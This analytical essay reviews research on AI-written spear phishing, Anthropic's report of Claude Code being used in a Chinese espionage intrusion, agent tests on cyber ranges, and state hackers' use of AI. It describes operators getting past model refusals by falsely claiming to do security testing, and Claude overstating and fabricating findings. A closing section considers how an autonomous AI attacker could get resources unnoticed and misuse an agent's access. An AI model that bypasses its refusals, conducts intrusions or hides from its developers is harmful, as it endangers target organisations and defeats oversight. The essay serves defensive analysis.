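The teams that broke into mailboxes in 2025 and 2026 still had to research their targets and write the lures, and somebody had to use the access afterwards. AI models can now do part of both jobs. A large language model, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT and Claude, can search the web for facts about a person and write an email around them. Connected to hacking tools, it can also look for software flaws and try stolen passwords. Researchers have tested AI-run phishing on thousands of people. Public knowledge of AI-run hacking comes mostly from Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, and from tests on simulated networks.

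### AI emails against expert emails in 2024

For *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024), Heiding, Lermen and colleagues recruited 101 people through flyers and mailing lists at universities. They told participants to expect targeted marketing emails, but not that the emails would imitate phishing or that their clicks would be recorded. They then randomly assigned each person to one of four groups.

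The tool started from a participant's affiliation and field of study. OpenAI's GPT-4o searched the web and wrote a profile of the person, usually after reading two to five pages, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet used the profile to write an email. The profile was accurate and useful in 88% of cases and described the wrong person in 4%.

| Email | How far the senders tailored it | Clicked the link |
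|---|---|---|
| Control, adapted from ordinary spam | Mentioned a research seminar | 12% |
| Written by human experts | One email for the whole group | 54% |
| Written by AI without human help | A separate email for each person | 54% |
| Written by AI, checked by a human | A separate email for each person | 56% |

The AI emails clearly did better than the spam, but it is much less certain that they matched the experts, because each group had only about 25 people. In a group that small, a measured rate of 54% could reflect a true rate from about 35% to 70%. Only 60 of the 101 participants clicked or claimed their $5 reward within a week, so some of the others may never have seen the email.

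The experts also had an easier task than a state's spear phisher, because they wrote one email for the whole group. Everyone in the group was connected with a university, so an offer of places on research projects suited them all. The experiment therefore compared individual AI emails with one good group email, and did not test how well an expert could do by writing to each person separately.

The clearest benefit of using AI was the time it saved. When the researchers did the work by hand for four targets, they spent about 34 minutes per target, including more than 23 minutes on research. Checking and correcting the AI's work took less than three minutes, and the fully automated version cost about four cents per email. The human checkers changed the text of nearly half the emails, but three-quarters of those changes affected only one or a few words.

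The AI companies had trained their models to refuse requests for phishing emails, but the researchers easily got around these refusals. They pointed out that a good phishing email and an honest invitation may differ only in the sender's intention, so stricter refusals would also block legitimate users.

The work appeared in a journal in June 2026 as *Evaluating Large Language Models’ Ability to Automate Spear Phishing*. This version reports the same participants and click rates, so despite its date it is evidence about the models of 2024.

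### The experiment at a German university

*A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam and colleagues, 2026) was a later, much larger test with less favorable results for AI. The researchers worked with the Technical University of Braunschweig, which regularly sends its staff simulated phishing emails as training. They covered 7,741 employees and found public information linked to the email addresses of 4,010 of them.

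AI models searched the web for each address, wrote a short profile, invented a plausible sender and composed an email. For comparison, a senior researcher with phishing experience wrote to 100 randomly chosen employees by hand, spending five minutes on research and two on writing for each. Everyone else received one of two generic emails, one written by people and one by AI.

| Email | Delivered | Clicks | Rate |
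|---|---|---|---|
| Personalised by hand | 99 | 24 | 24.2% |
| Personalised by AI | 3,177 | 330 | 10.4% |
| Generic, written by people | 1,918 | 79 | 4.1% |
| Generic, written by AI | 1,735 | 65 | 3.7% |

Czybik and colleagues give 10.0% for the AI-personalised emails, which is the share of emails sent. The table uses delivered emails throughout.

The researchers concluded that AI personalisation almost triples the click rate, but their own control groups suggest a smaller effect. Most people who received a generic email had no public profile, and they clicked less often than recipients who had one. The researchers also sent generic emails to 600 employees with public profiles, of whom about 7% clicked on the AI-written version and about 5% on the human-written one. The click rate for personalised emails was between one and a half times and twice as high as in these groups. Even that estimate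 is uncertain because each group had only about 300 people.

The employees with the most information online were the least likely to click on the personalised emails. Their click rate was 6.3%, compared with more than 12% for everyone else who received one, and barely above the same group's rate for generic emails. The researchers found that when the models worked from long profiles, they used slightly fewer of the details and wrote emails less closely related to the person's actual work. This matters for state hacking because officials, executives and well-known researchers tend to have long public records. But the result may reflect a weakness of the particular models. The researchers used fairly small models that they could run on their own machines, partly for privacy, and in a small trial ChatGPT wrote better profiles.

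Other features of the experiment also lowered the rates. The university had told its employees that a phishing exercise was coming, and many had been through earlier ones. It had also exempted the sending server from its spam filter, which could have raised the rates. But when the researchers ran the emails through the university's commercial filters, the filters flagged only one of 3,949.

The hand-written emails did more than twice as well as the AI's. Only 99 were delivered, so their true rate could be from about 17% to 34%, but even the low end is above the AI's rate. Each took seven minutes, which a state group can easily spare for a single ambassador or systems administrator.

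The time saved matters more in a broad campaign. One person spending seven minutes on each of the 3,907 accounts that the GRU targeted in 2015 and 2016 would need about 456 hours, or more than eleven working weeks. Czybik's models produced 4,010 emails in about 50 hours on one graphics processor, for about $120.

### Details that help and details that hurt

A survey published in September 2026 helps explain why more personal information does not always make a better lure. Francia, Hansen and colleagues (2026), in *Engineered Persuasion*, had 180 working adults in the United States judge emails that GPT-4o had written about their own jobs. The participants knew that the emails were simulated phishing. The emails came in four levels of detail, and each level added to the one before:

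- the person's workplace
- their name and job title
- their responsibilities
- a colleague's name and a shared project

People said they would open the link in 31.9% of answers at the first level and 43.0% at the fourth. The share was a little over 36% at both the second and third levels, and neither differed clearly from the first.

Participants also explained what had made the emails more or less convincing. About a third of their remarks on personal details were negative, usually because a detail was wrong or vague. One email mentioned lesson plans to somebody who doesn't write any. Nearly all the remarks on how the request arrived were negative, for example because the company would normally have used Teams or telephoned. A model that has read only public pages is unlikely to know such habits, but an intruder who has already read a colleague's mail can learn them.

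Among answers that did not choose the link, the share reporting the email as phishing fell from 37% at the lowest level of detail to 28% at the highest, and more people deleted it without reporting it. In a real company, fewer reports would mean fewer early warnings, although people may behave differently at work than in a survey.

Social media can supply the details. Pourabbas Vafa, Saha Roy and Nilizadeh (2026), in *Context-Aware Spear Phishing*, generated about 18,000 emails from the public posts of 200 Instagram users. They found that ten to fifteen posts per person were enough for the models. In their user study, the AI emails aroused less suspicion than real phishing emails from an industry database. That is a fairly weak test, since the real emails were also less personal. The models invented most of the names, places and organisations in the emails, and only one or two details came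 from the person's own posts. Recipients may not notice invented details about a concert or a charity, but Francia's participants caught some about their own workplace.

### Longer conversations

TA419 relied on exchanging messages with AI policy experts before sending the harmful link, and a test with a single email does not measure the effect of such an exchange. The nearest experiment concerns romance scams, in which criminals build a victim's trust over a long time before asking for money. In *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025), researchers told 22 participants that they would be talking to two people, but one of the two was an AI model imitating the way people text.

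The participants rated the AI as more trustworthy than the human. When each partner later made a request, 46% of participants (about ten people) complied with the AI's and 18% (about four) with the human's. The sample is very small, but having the same participants deal with both partners strengthens the comparison. The result does not show that the AI could have kept up a false professional identity with someone who could check it. The people who robbed Drift met its staff at conferences, which a language model can't do.

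### What a click shows about a guarded target

The two field experiments measured whether people clicked on a link. But *Assessing Spear-Phishing Website Generation in Large Language Model Coding Agents* (2026) points out that a click often fails to compromise a system, because security software checks links and blocks automatic downloads. The victim normally still has to type a password or run a program.

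*Phishing Research Challenges Conventional Security Awareness Testing* (Townsend, 2026) covers an analysis of 2.47 million simulated attacks. The analysis led to the advice that companies testing their own staff should measure leaked credentials and reported emails as well as clicks. Even a leaked password may be useless to the attacker, as it was at Cloudflare in 2022.

The importance of a click rate also depends on how many people the attacker could usefully target. Suppose an attacker emails 30 employees of a company, who each decide independently whether to click. If each has a 4% chance of clicking, the chance that at least one does is about 71%. At 10%, it is about 96%. An attacker who needs any foothold in a large organisation would often get a click with a mediocre email, so better emails add fairly little. Better writing helps much more, in relative terms, when the attacker needs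 one particular person to click.

No published experiment has measured how people such as ministers or heads of bank payments departments respond to AI-assisted spear phishing. The participants have been students, university employees and paid survey-takers. Senior targets may have an assistant who reads their mail first, a security team to ask and a phishing-resistant login, but they may also be busier and receive plausible requests from strangers more often. Francia and colleagues chose a survey because a field test would have meant sending highly personal deceptions to real workplaces, and that objection is stronger for a minister's office.

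In 2016, the GRU's fake Google alerts had click rates of 9% for campaign accounts and 27% for personal ones. Both rates fall within the range of the experiments, so the GRU's targets were not obviously harder to fool than university staff. The comparison is loose, because the GRU often wrote to the same person several times.

AI may also help defenders detect phishing. Heiding and colleagues tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 381 emails, and it flagged 97% of the 363 phishing emails and none of the 18 legitimate ones. Eighteen legitimate emails are too few to show that the model would be usable in an office. Its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 15%, and at that rate staff would soon ignore its warnings.

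### Claude in a Chinese espionage campaign

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected hackers using its model in a large espionage operation against about 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the operation to a Chinese state-sponsored group. Anthropic confirmed "a handful" of successful intrusions.

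The hackers had connected Claude Code, a version of the model that can run commands on a computer, to security-testing tools. Most of these were free and publicly available, and the group wrote code mainly to join them together. Several copies of Claude then worked in parallel on different targets. Anthropic trains the model to refuse such work, so the operators falsely told it that they worked for security companies and were testing defences. Anthropic does not describe a deceptive message to anyone at the target organisations.

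The attackers got in through software flaws. In the example Anthropic describes in detail, Claude mapped the target's systems, found a flaw in a server, and wrote and tested code to exploit it. After a human operator read its findings and approved the attack, Claude used the flaw to get a foothold.

| Stage | Claude's part | The operators' part |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing targets | Very little | Chose the organisations |
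| Exploring from outside | Mapped systems and looked for weaknesses at several targets at once | Gave general direction |
| Getting in | One to four hours of finding, testing and using a flaw | Two to ten minutes of review and approval |
| Lateral movement | Collected credentials and tested where they worked | Reviewed the credentials and authorised access to especially sensitive systems |
| Taking data | Two to six hours of searching databases and sorting the contents by value | Five to twenty minutes of review, then a decision on what to take |
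| Handing over | Kept written records of the whole operation | Apparently passed the access to other teams |

Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work, meaning the individual steps of the intrusions. In the two timed examples, the operators worked for roughly 3% to 6% of the time. Their higher overall share of 10% to 20% presumably includes starting the campaigns and making decisions that took longer.

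These percentages are weak evidence of how much of the necessary skill came from the AI. Anthropic based its estimate on the speed, volume and pattern of requests, which reached several operations per second at the peak, and a machine that works faster will account for a larger share of the steps. People had also designed the system that divided up the work. Still, a model did much of the searching and sorting in this campaign, while in 2016 GRU officers did the equivalent work themselves, using X-Agent to follow what DCCC employees typed.

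Claude also often overstated what it had found and sometimes made things up. It reported credentials that did not work and presented publicly available information as important discoveries. The operators therefore had to check its results, which Anthropic considered an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. These mistakes would be serious in an operation like the one at Bangladesh Bank, where the thieves' own mistakes in the payment orders contributed to their losing most of the money. Such errors matter less in a search across 30 organisations, where a false lead wastes an hour and the operators can move on to another target.

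Anthropic could see the hackers' instructions and Claude's work, which gives its account unusual detail. But it saw only what happened on its own service. It named no victims, published no evidence for the attribution to China and gave no technical details that other companies could use to look for the same intruders. It also sells Claude for defensive security work and used the case to recommend AI for that purpose. The low success rate is hard to interpret, because nobody knows how many of the 30 organisations a human team would have broken into in the same time.

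### Tests on simulated networks

A cyber range is a simulated network in which people or AI agents can practise attacks without harming anyone. Liu, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *AGENTCYBERRANGE*, built one of the largest open tests of this kind for AI agents. One part contains 15 real web applications with 110 flaws that an agent has to find and exploit from outside. The other has eight imitation company networks with 156 internal machines, where the agent starts from an entry point and has to gain higher privileges, reuse credentials and move between machines. Some of the networks also have defences, including decoy machines that attract intruders and expose them.

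The researchers tested six AI systems. The best was OpenAI's GPT-5.5, running in the company's coding tool Codex.

| Task | No hints | With detailed hints |
|---|---|---|
| Breaking in through web applications | 16.1% | 33.0% |
| Working through an internal network | 31.7% | 46.3% |

The hints for the web applications gave the location and type of each flaw, and those for the networks included the layout and the known flaws on the machines. Hints doubled the success rate for web applications, so finding the weakness was a large part of the difficulty, but the system still failed on two-thirds of the flaws.

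The two rows use different tasks and scoring, so they do not show that the work after a foothold is easier for AI than getting in. The agents missed hidden parts of applications, gave different results on repeat runs, and failed at attacks that needed several steps in a row. They also set off the decoys and left traces that would warn a defender. But they found flaws the researchers had not planted, including a previously unknown one in ComfyUI, a popular image-generation program, and they altered their attacks to get past defensive software.

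The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, uses a cyber range called The Last Ones. According to Liu and colleagues, a complete attack on it is a chain of 32 steps, and the range is not open for others to run.

Small differences in reliability compound over a long chain of steps. An agent that succeeds at each step 95% of the time, and can't retry, would finish all 32 in about 19% of attempts. At 99%, it would finish in about 72%. Real agents can often retry, but each failed attempt gives the defenders another chance to detect the intrusion.

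These scores date from June 2026, and AI companies have since released stronger models, so agents could probably do more in December than the scores indicate. The researchers also ran the agents without a person to correct them. The Chinese group's operators in 2025 could discard false findings and direct the model towards promising ones, so a team like that should do better than the same model working alone.

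### How state groups used AI in 2026

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. According to Reuters' *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026), the company found that criminals and state-backed hackers were increasingly using AI to organise and carry out large parts of their attacks. People still often supervised the tools instead of operating them.

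CyberScoop reported that one of the cases was a suspected Russian espionage campaign against more than 20 organisations. In another, Chinese undergraduates ran a workshop for producing exploits. Anthropic concluded that AI had removed the skill advantage that state hackers used to have over lone criminals.

That conclusion may be right about writing exploits, and the undergraduates are a good example, but it is less convincing for whole operations. The attackers in Ukraine had to understand electricity dispatching, and the thieves at Bangladesh Bank needed people in Manila to collect the money. States can also pay a team for a year without expecting a profit, and protect it from arrest.

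Anthropic's data also suggest which stages of an intrusion hackers use AI for. *Anthropic's first year of AI threat intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model*, a summary by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, reports that 67.3% of 832 accounts had used AI to write malware. Only 6.5% had used it for lateral movement, and its use for phishing had fallen by 8.6%. The firm thought attackers had moved on to more important uses.

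Another explanation is that phishing is harder to detect. Malicious software looks suspicious to the company whose model writes it, but a request for a polite conference invitation does not. Heiding and colleagues encountered this problem when they considered how AI companies could block phishing without blocking ordinary correspondence. The accounts in Anthropic's data had been recognised as malicious, so they probably underrepresent hackers who wanted only well-written emails. The figures also do not separate state groups from criminals.

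Anthropic's monitoring may miss the more careful state groups altogether. Mishcon de Reya notes that sophisticated attackers may deliberately use other companies' models, or download open ones, to avoid it. In their experiment, Czybik and colleagues ran open models on their own hardware, where no AI company could monitor their use, to write messages to more than 3,000 employees.

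## What the division of labour implies for an AI attacker

AI models can now do some of the work that state hackers did by hand between 2011 and 2016. How much this matters depends on which part of the work was hard, which the table compares across the five main cases. Its last column is a judgement made in hindsight.

| Case | What the deception delivered | Technical work before and after | Time from email to effect | Outcome | Measure most likely to have stopped it |
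|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RSA, 2011 | Control of one employee's computer | Before: a zero-day exploit for Flash. After: taking over several layers of accounts and copying out the SecurID data | At most 11 days to the theft | Theft of SecurID data, which somebody later used in a failed attempt on Lockheed Martin | Keeping the SecurID secrets where office accounts could not reach them |
| Sony Pictures, 2014 | Apparently, control of one employee's computer | Before: a malicious program and its servers. After: mapping the network, obtaining an administrator's credentials, preparing the wiper | 60 days | Loss of about half the studio's computers, and publication of its files | A second factor for administrators, and separate servers for sensitive files |
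| Ukraine's power grid, 2015 | Probably, footholds in three office networks | Before: infected Office documents. After: stealing logins, learning three control systems, writing firmware | Six to nine months | A power cut of several hours for about 225,000 customers | A second factor on the connection to the control network |
| Bangladesh Bank, 2016 | Probably, control of an office computer | Before: a malicious program posing as a CV. After: reaching the SWIFT server, studying the payment system, building tools to hide the orders | About a year | Theft of $81 million out of nearly $1 billion requested | A separate network for the SWIFT computers |
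| Democratic Party, 2016 | Podesta's mailbox and a DCCC employee's password | Before: fake login pages and servers. After: none at Podesta's account beyond copying it. In the committees' networks, recording keystrokes and moving from the DCCC to the DNC | Two days for Podesta, 49 for the DNC's emails | Publication of the emails during an election campaign | Phishing-resistant logins |

In four of the five cases, the most promising defensive measure applies after the attackers have gained a foothold. Blocking the email would have stopped that attempt, but the senders could have tried again, as Sony's attackers did for more than three weeks. The Democratic Party case is the exception because Podesta's password gave the GRU everything it wanted from his account.

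The table exaggerates how often a foothold leads to serious harm, because intruders who fool an employee and then get no further rarely make the news.

### The argument

The cases suggest an argument about AI attackers:

1. Deception gave the attackers a foothold, at modest cost.
2. The harm came from skilled work that usually took weeks or months.
3. AI agents can do a growing share of both.
4. The skilled work, which used to be the scarce part, therefore becomes cheaper, and one AI system could fill every role in an intrusion.

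Zhuo, Ding and colleagues (2026) make a general version of this argument in *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack*. For more than a decade, they write, a shortage of skilled people has made attackers either concentrate on a few valuable targets or use crude automatic tools against thousands. Defenders came to assume that no attacker had the resources to tailor an attack to every organisation. AI agents undermine that assumption because they can adapt to each victim at little extra cost. The agents don't have to be expert hackers, because an attacker can fail often and still profit if each attempt costs little.

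Zhuo and colleagues have in mind an attacker who wants money from many victims and has no state backing. State hackers often want something from one particular organisation. The GRU officers who wanted the DNC's emails could not have substituted another organisation's, and a clumsy failed attempt would have warned the DNC.

The argument still applies to states in some respects. Espionage campaigns such as GhostNet cover many organisations and can tolerate failures. Attackers have also often reached a well-defended target through a weaker one, such as the DCCC, the contractor KeyPoint or a business partner of Lockheed Martin. Zhuo and colleagues expect AI agents to make neglected systems worth attacking and then move into more sensitive ones. A state that wants to get into one ministry could try all of the ministry's suppliers.

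### Two illustrations with invented numbers

As an invented example, suppose that each person who receives a lure independently has a 5% chance of falling for it. If the attacker writes to 30 people, the chance that at least one falls for it is 1 − 0.95³⁰, or 79%. If only four people have the access the attacker needs, the chance is 19%. To reach 79% with four recipients, the lure would have to fool each of them about 32% of the time, more than six times as often. Better research and writing therefore help most against a small group.

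Real recipients are not independent, because a mail filter that catches one copy will probably catch them all. Writing to more people also makes it more likely that someone reports the email. If each recipient had a 10% chance of reporting it, the security team would get at least one report 96% of the time with 30 recipients and 34% of the time with four.

Suppose an intrusion succeeds only if the attackers get a foothold and then complete the follow-through. The chance of success is then the probability of getting a foothold multiplied by the probability of completing the follow-through from there.

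| Chance of a foothold | Chance of completing the follow-through | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 5% | 4% |
| 95% | 5% | 4.75% |
| 80% | 40% | 32% |
| 95% | 40% | 38% |

How much an attacker gains from better deception or better follow-through depends entirely on the starting numbers. An attacker who already has an 80% chance of a foothold has little room to improve it, so better deception adds only about a fifth to the chance of success, while better follow-through multiplies it by eight. Podesta's case was the reverse, because copying the mailbox was easy once the GRU had the password. If the chance of a foothold is 19% and the chance of completing the follow-through is 95%, doubling the chance of a foothold doubles the chance of success, while perfecting the follow-through adds only about a twentieth.

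The argument therefore needs evidence that follow-through was usually the weak point, and there is some from cases where the attackers were already inside. An RSA employee interrupted the theft partway, Lockheed Martin's staff caught the intruder who had a valid login, and the thieves at Bangladesh Bank lost most of the money to their own mistakes and other people's suspicions. The same North Korean group apparently never got a foothold at AMC Theatres, so the weak point there was the deception.

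### Whether deception was cheap

The claim about modest cost fits the cases up to 2016 fairly well. Bangladesh Bank's attackers sent much the same job application to several banks, and Lukashev's fake Google alerts needed little more than an email address. The RSA intrusion fits less well because its one-line email depended on a zero-day that was probably expensive.

It fits recent cases less well. The people who robbed Drift in 2026 spent six months getting to know its staff, and the approach to the maintainer of Axios began about two weeks before the attack. In both cases much of the effort went into the conversation, because the target had access close to what the thieves wanted. An AI that makes technical work easier would help such an operation less than one that can keep up a false identity for months.

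Attackers also deceived people after gaining a foothold. Bangladesh Bank's attackers hid the fraudulent orders from the staff who would have checked them, and the GRU invented a Romanian hacker and courted reporters. AI may not add much to influence work like the GRU's yet. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) reports that propagandists from Russia, Iran, China and Saudi Arabia used AI to produce material, but that none of it had given their campaigns a breakthrough capability.

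### How much of the work AI can do

In the Chinese operation that Anthropic detected in 2025, an AI model carried out most of the intrusion steps under human direction. Google's May 2026 findings add evidence from other groups and from more stages of an intrusion.

Google Threat Intelligence Group saw attackers ask AI models to map the finance, security and personnel departments of large companies, along with their outside partners. One attacker wanted the exact make and model of a particular person's computer, and photographs of the person using it. This research helps with both halves of an intrusion, writing to the right person and choosing an exploit that works on their machine.

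The North Korean group APT45 sent thousands of repetitive prompts to analyse known flaws and test exploits for them, which Google thought would be impractical without AI. A suspected Chinese group used two AI agents against a Japanese technology company and an East Asian cybersecurity platform. One agent kept a record of the systems it had found and chose its next scanning tool by itself. Google describes both agents as finding and checking weaknesses, which is an early stage of an intrusion.

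AI has also begun to operate machines after a break-in. PROMPTSPY, a malicious program for Android phones, sends a description of what is on the screen to a Google AI model. The model replies with the next tap or swipe, and the program carries it out. In 2011 Hutchins and his co-authors at Lockheed Martin observed that attackers usually did this stage by hand. People still set PROMPTSPY's goals, but they don't have to operate the phone themselves.

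In February 2026 Zhuo and colleagues judged that chaining several exploits together was much harder for AI agents than reconnaissance, which they took to include writing and sending phishing emails. Liu and colleagues found in June that agents often failed at long sequences of steps inside a network and set off decoys. If that was typical, AI had by then done more to reduce the work in the easy half of an intrusion than in the half that requires scarce skills. Stronger models have come out since, so the gap is probably smaller now.

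### One system in every role

The GRU's operation against the Democrats needed someone to send the lures, developers, people to watch the infected computers and a separate unit to help with publication. Dividing the work this way can lead to mistakes. The North Korean hackers apparently confused two intrusions at Bangladesh Bank, and they may have forgotten to change the sender's name on the email that got them into Sony. A single AI system with a complete record of the operation might avoid such mistakes, and it could work on several victims at once, at any hour.

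An attacker using AI could also make the same mistake everywhere. If a model misreads one kind of server, all the copies working for the attacker will probably misread it too, and a defender who recognises one intrusion may recognise the rest. Unlike any single victim in 2016, the AI company that runs the model can see every stage at once, as Anthropic did in 2025, and can close the attacker's accounts.

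An attacker who runs an open model on their own computers avoids that risk. A central argument from Zhuo and colleagues is that filtering a model's training data, teaching it to refuse and checking its output all fail once the attacker controls the model, because a little retraining can remove the refusals. They may be too dismissive, since safeguards on the strongest models still matter if the open ones are worse. Google describes a trade in anonymous access to premium models, with software that registers accounts automatically, which suggests that attackers want the strongest ones.

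### Whether an AI attacker would need deception at all

An AI that is good at finding software flaws might skip deception, as Claude's operators did in the 2025 campaign. Mandiant traces far more intrusions to exploited flaws than to phishing emails. E-ISAC and SANS warned in 2016 that the attackers in Ukraine might next use exploits that require no deception.

Better defences could instead push attackers towards phishing. Google uses AI to find flaws and write the fixes, and other software makers can do the same. If they find flaws faster than attackers do, the remaining weakness will more often be a person who can be persuaded to give an attacker access. This is plausible for new software from large companies, but much less so for old equipment that nobody updates. The allied agencies that investigated Salt Typhoon, the group that broke into telephone companies, found that it had exploited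 flaws with published fixes.

An exploit and a deception can also depend on each other. In May 2026 Google reported the first zero-day exploit that it believed criminals had developed with AI. The exploit bypassed two-factor authentication in a popular administration tool but required a valid password, so the criminals would still have had to steal or phish one. Google inferred the use of AI from the style of the code, which included an invented severity score. Google worked with the tool's maker and thinks it may have stopped the criminals before they used the exploit widely.

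If attackers stop needing deception, the claim about footholds will be wrong. The conclusion about follow-through will still hold, because an intruder who enters through a router still has to find the valuable data and get it out.

### What the states supplied besides skill

The five operations also relied on things that AI agents do not provide. According to Shields's affidavit in the US Department of Justice complaint, North Korea employed Park through a front company, Chosun Expo. The company's programmers in Dalian, China, did ordinary paid work for clients around the world, which gave the state income and a presence abroad. Park has never stood trial. The attackers in Ukraine probably tested their firmware on their own equipment. The thieves who stole from Bangladesh Bank needed people in Manila to withdraw the money.

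Infrastructure seems to have been a smaller obstacle. According to the U.S. Department of Justice indictment, the officers laundered only about $95,000 to pay for servers and web addresses. A state's advantage came more from paying salaries and employing officers whom nobody could arrest.

Some of what a state provides has become easier to get without one. The Bybit thieves, for example, didn't need bank accounts in false names to take the money. AI also reduces the number of people who need protection from arrest. But stolen information is still useful only if somebody wants it. Podesta's emails did damage because WikiLeaks published them in batches and newspapers covered them, while the documents stolen from Trump's campaign in 2024 had little effect.

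Zhuo and colleagues consider another objection, that attackers who need stealth and discipline will hesitate to rely on unreliable tools. They reply that criminals adopted phishing kits and exploit kits while these still worked badly, because they were cheap. Google and Anthropic have since described state groups using agents, which supports the reply as far as adoption goes. The objection still applies to sabotage. The attackers in Ukraine had to open breakers at three companies within half an hour, and an agent that made a mistake at the first would have alerted the other two.

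### Which defences break which stage

Defenders have several chances to stop an intrusion, and some defences work better than others against a faster or more skilful attacker.

| Stage | Defence | Case where it would have helped | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stealing a login | Phishing-resistant login | Podesta, the DCCC | Malicious programs, copied sessions, victims who approve the attacker's login on a genuine page |
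| Running a malicious program | Blocking macros and unapproved programs | Sony, Ukraine, Bangladesh Bank | Intruders who use real logins and approved tools |
| Lateral movement | Separate networks, and a second factor at each crossing | Sony, Ukraine, Bangladesh Bank, the DNC | An infected computer whose user may cross |
| Exfiltration | Watching for unusual traffic | RSA, Sony | Slow copying that resembles normal work |
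| Causing the effect | Confirmation through a separate channel, and limits on each workstation | Ukraine, Bangladesh Bank | Staff who confirm what a falsified screen shows them |
| Recovery | Backups and manual operation | Sony, Ukraine | Stolen data |

According to E-ISAC and SANS, blocking unapproved programs would have done little for Ukraine's power companies after the first infections. In at least one instance the attackers used an unauthorised client that was not running on the companies' machines, and elsewhere in the attack they used remote-access features that the companies had already approved. The two organisations suggested limiting each workstation to one part of the grid, so that an intruder on one workstation could not switch off everything. They also suggested asking operators to confirm commands, allowing remote access only at set times, and preparing a way to pause commands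 from computers that might be compromised.

Such limits work even if nobody notices the attacker, so they should hold up better against AI than measures that rely on human attention. If the payment computers have no connection to the office network, moving through that network faster does not help an attacker reach them. An intruder can still look for a forgotten connection, and an AI agent can look more persistently than a person.

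Monitoring depends on defenders having time to respond. RSA's staff cut off the theft eleven days after the phishing email. In Anthropic's 2025 example, Claude took two to six hours to search databases and sort what it found.

Working faster could help an AI attacker stay hidden, as another set of invented numbers shows. If defenders have a 1% chance of noticing an intruder each day, the intruder has a 55% chance of staying hidden for 60 days. An AI that did the same work in six days would have a 94% chance. But if working faster made it ten times as easy to notice each day, its chance would fall to 53%, about the same as the slower intruder's. In Liu and colleagues' tests, agents set off decoys, which is some evidence that they are easier to notice than careful people. Nobody has published a comparison with a state group working in a real network.

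Recovery limits the harm whether the attacker is a person or an AI. Ukraine's power companies restored electricity within hours because engineers could go to the substations and work the breakers by hand. According to CyOTE (2025), a US government programme on energy system security, staff were still operating substations manually more than two months later because they could not control them remotely. An AI could have planned the attack faster, but it could not have stopped the engineers from going to the substations.

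Defenders can also use AI throughout. Zhuo and colleagues want them to train agents to attack, keep those agents in isolated and closely logged cyber ranges, and use what they learn to build agents that only defend. Zhuo and colleagues concede that it would be hard to keep attackers from getting such skills. Their proposal would help software makers and large companies most. A police investigator said that Bangladesh Bank had no firewall, and an organisation like that could make itself much safer with measures that were already old in 2016.

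### An AI working for a state and an AI acting on its own

A state that used an AI attacker would still supply the servers, the protection and the people to use the results. The main effect would probably be that a team could run more intrusions. Espionage is the most likely to grow, because governments rarely face serious consequences for it. Blackouts and wiper attacks are political decisions that risk retaliation, and cheaper labour does not remove that risk. A state's officers also have some control when their approval is required. In the 2025 campaign, they chose the organisations to target and decided which data to take.

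An AI system acting on its own initiative would have no such backing. It would have to get computers to run on, accounts and money without its developer or users noticing. It might copy mailboxes, destroy data or steal cryptocurrency without human helpers, but it would have to hire people or trick them into helping if it wanted to take money out of a bank branch or test firmware on real equipment. Deception might then matter more at the end of an operation than at the beginning.

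Such a system might not need a lure to get in, either. Companies give AI agents accounts so that they can write code, answer email or manage servers. An agent with an administrator's account would start with the access Sony's attackers had to steal from a senior IT employee. Phishing-resistant logins and spam filters would not stop it, because it would already be logged in with the company's permission. The company would have to rely on later defences, such as keeping the agent's account away from systems it does not need, watching what it copies, and requiring a person to confirm large payments or the deletion of data through a channel the agent cannot alter.
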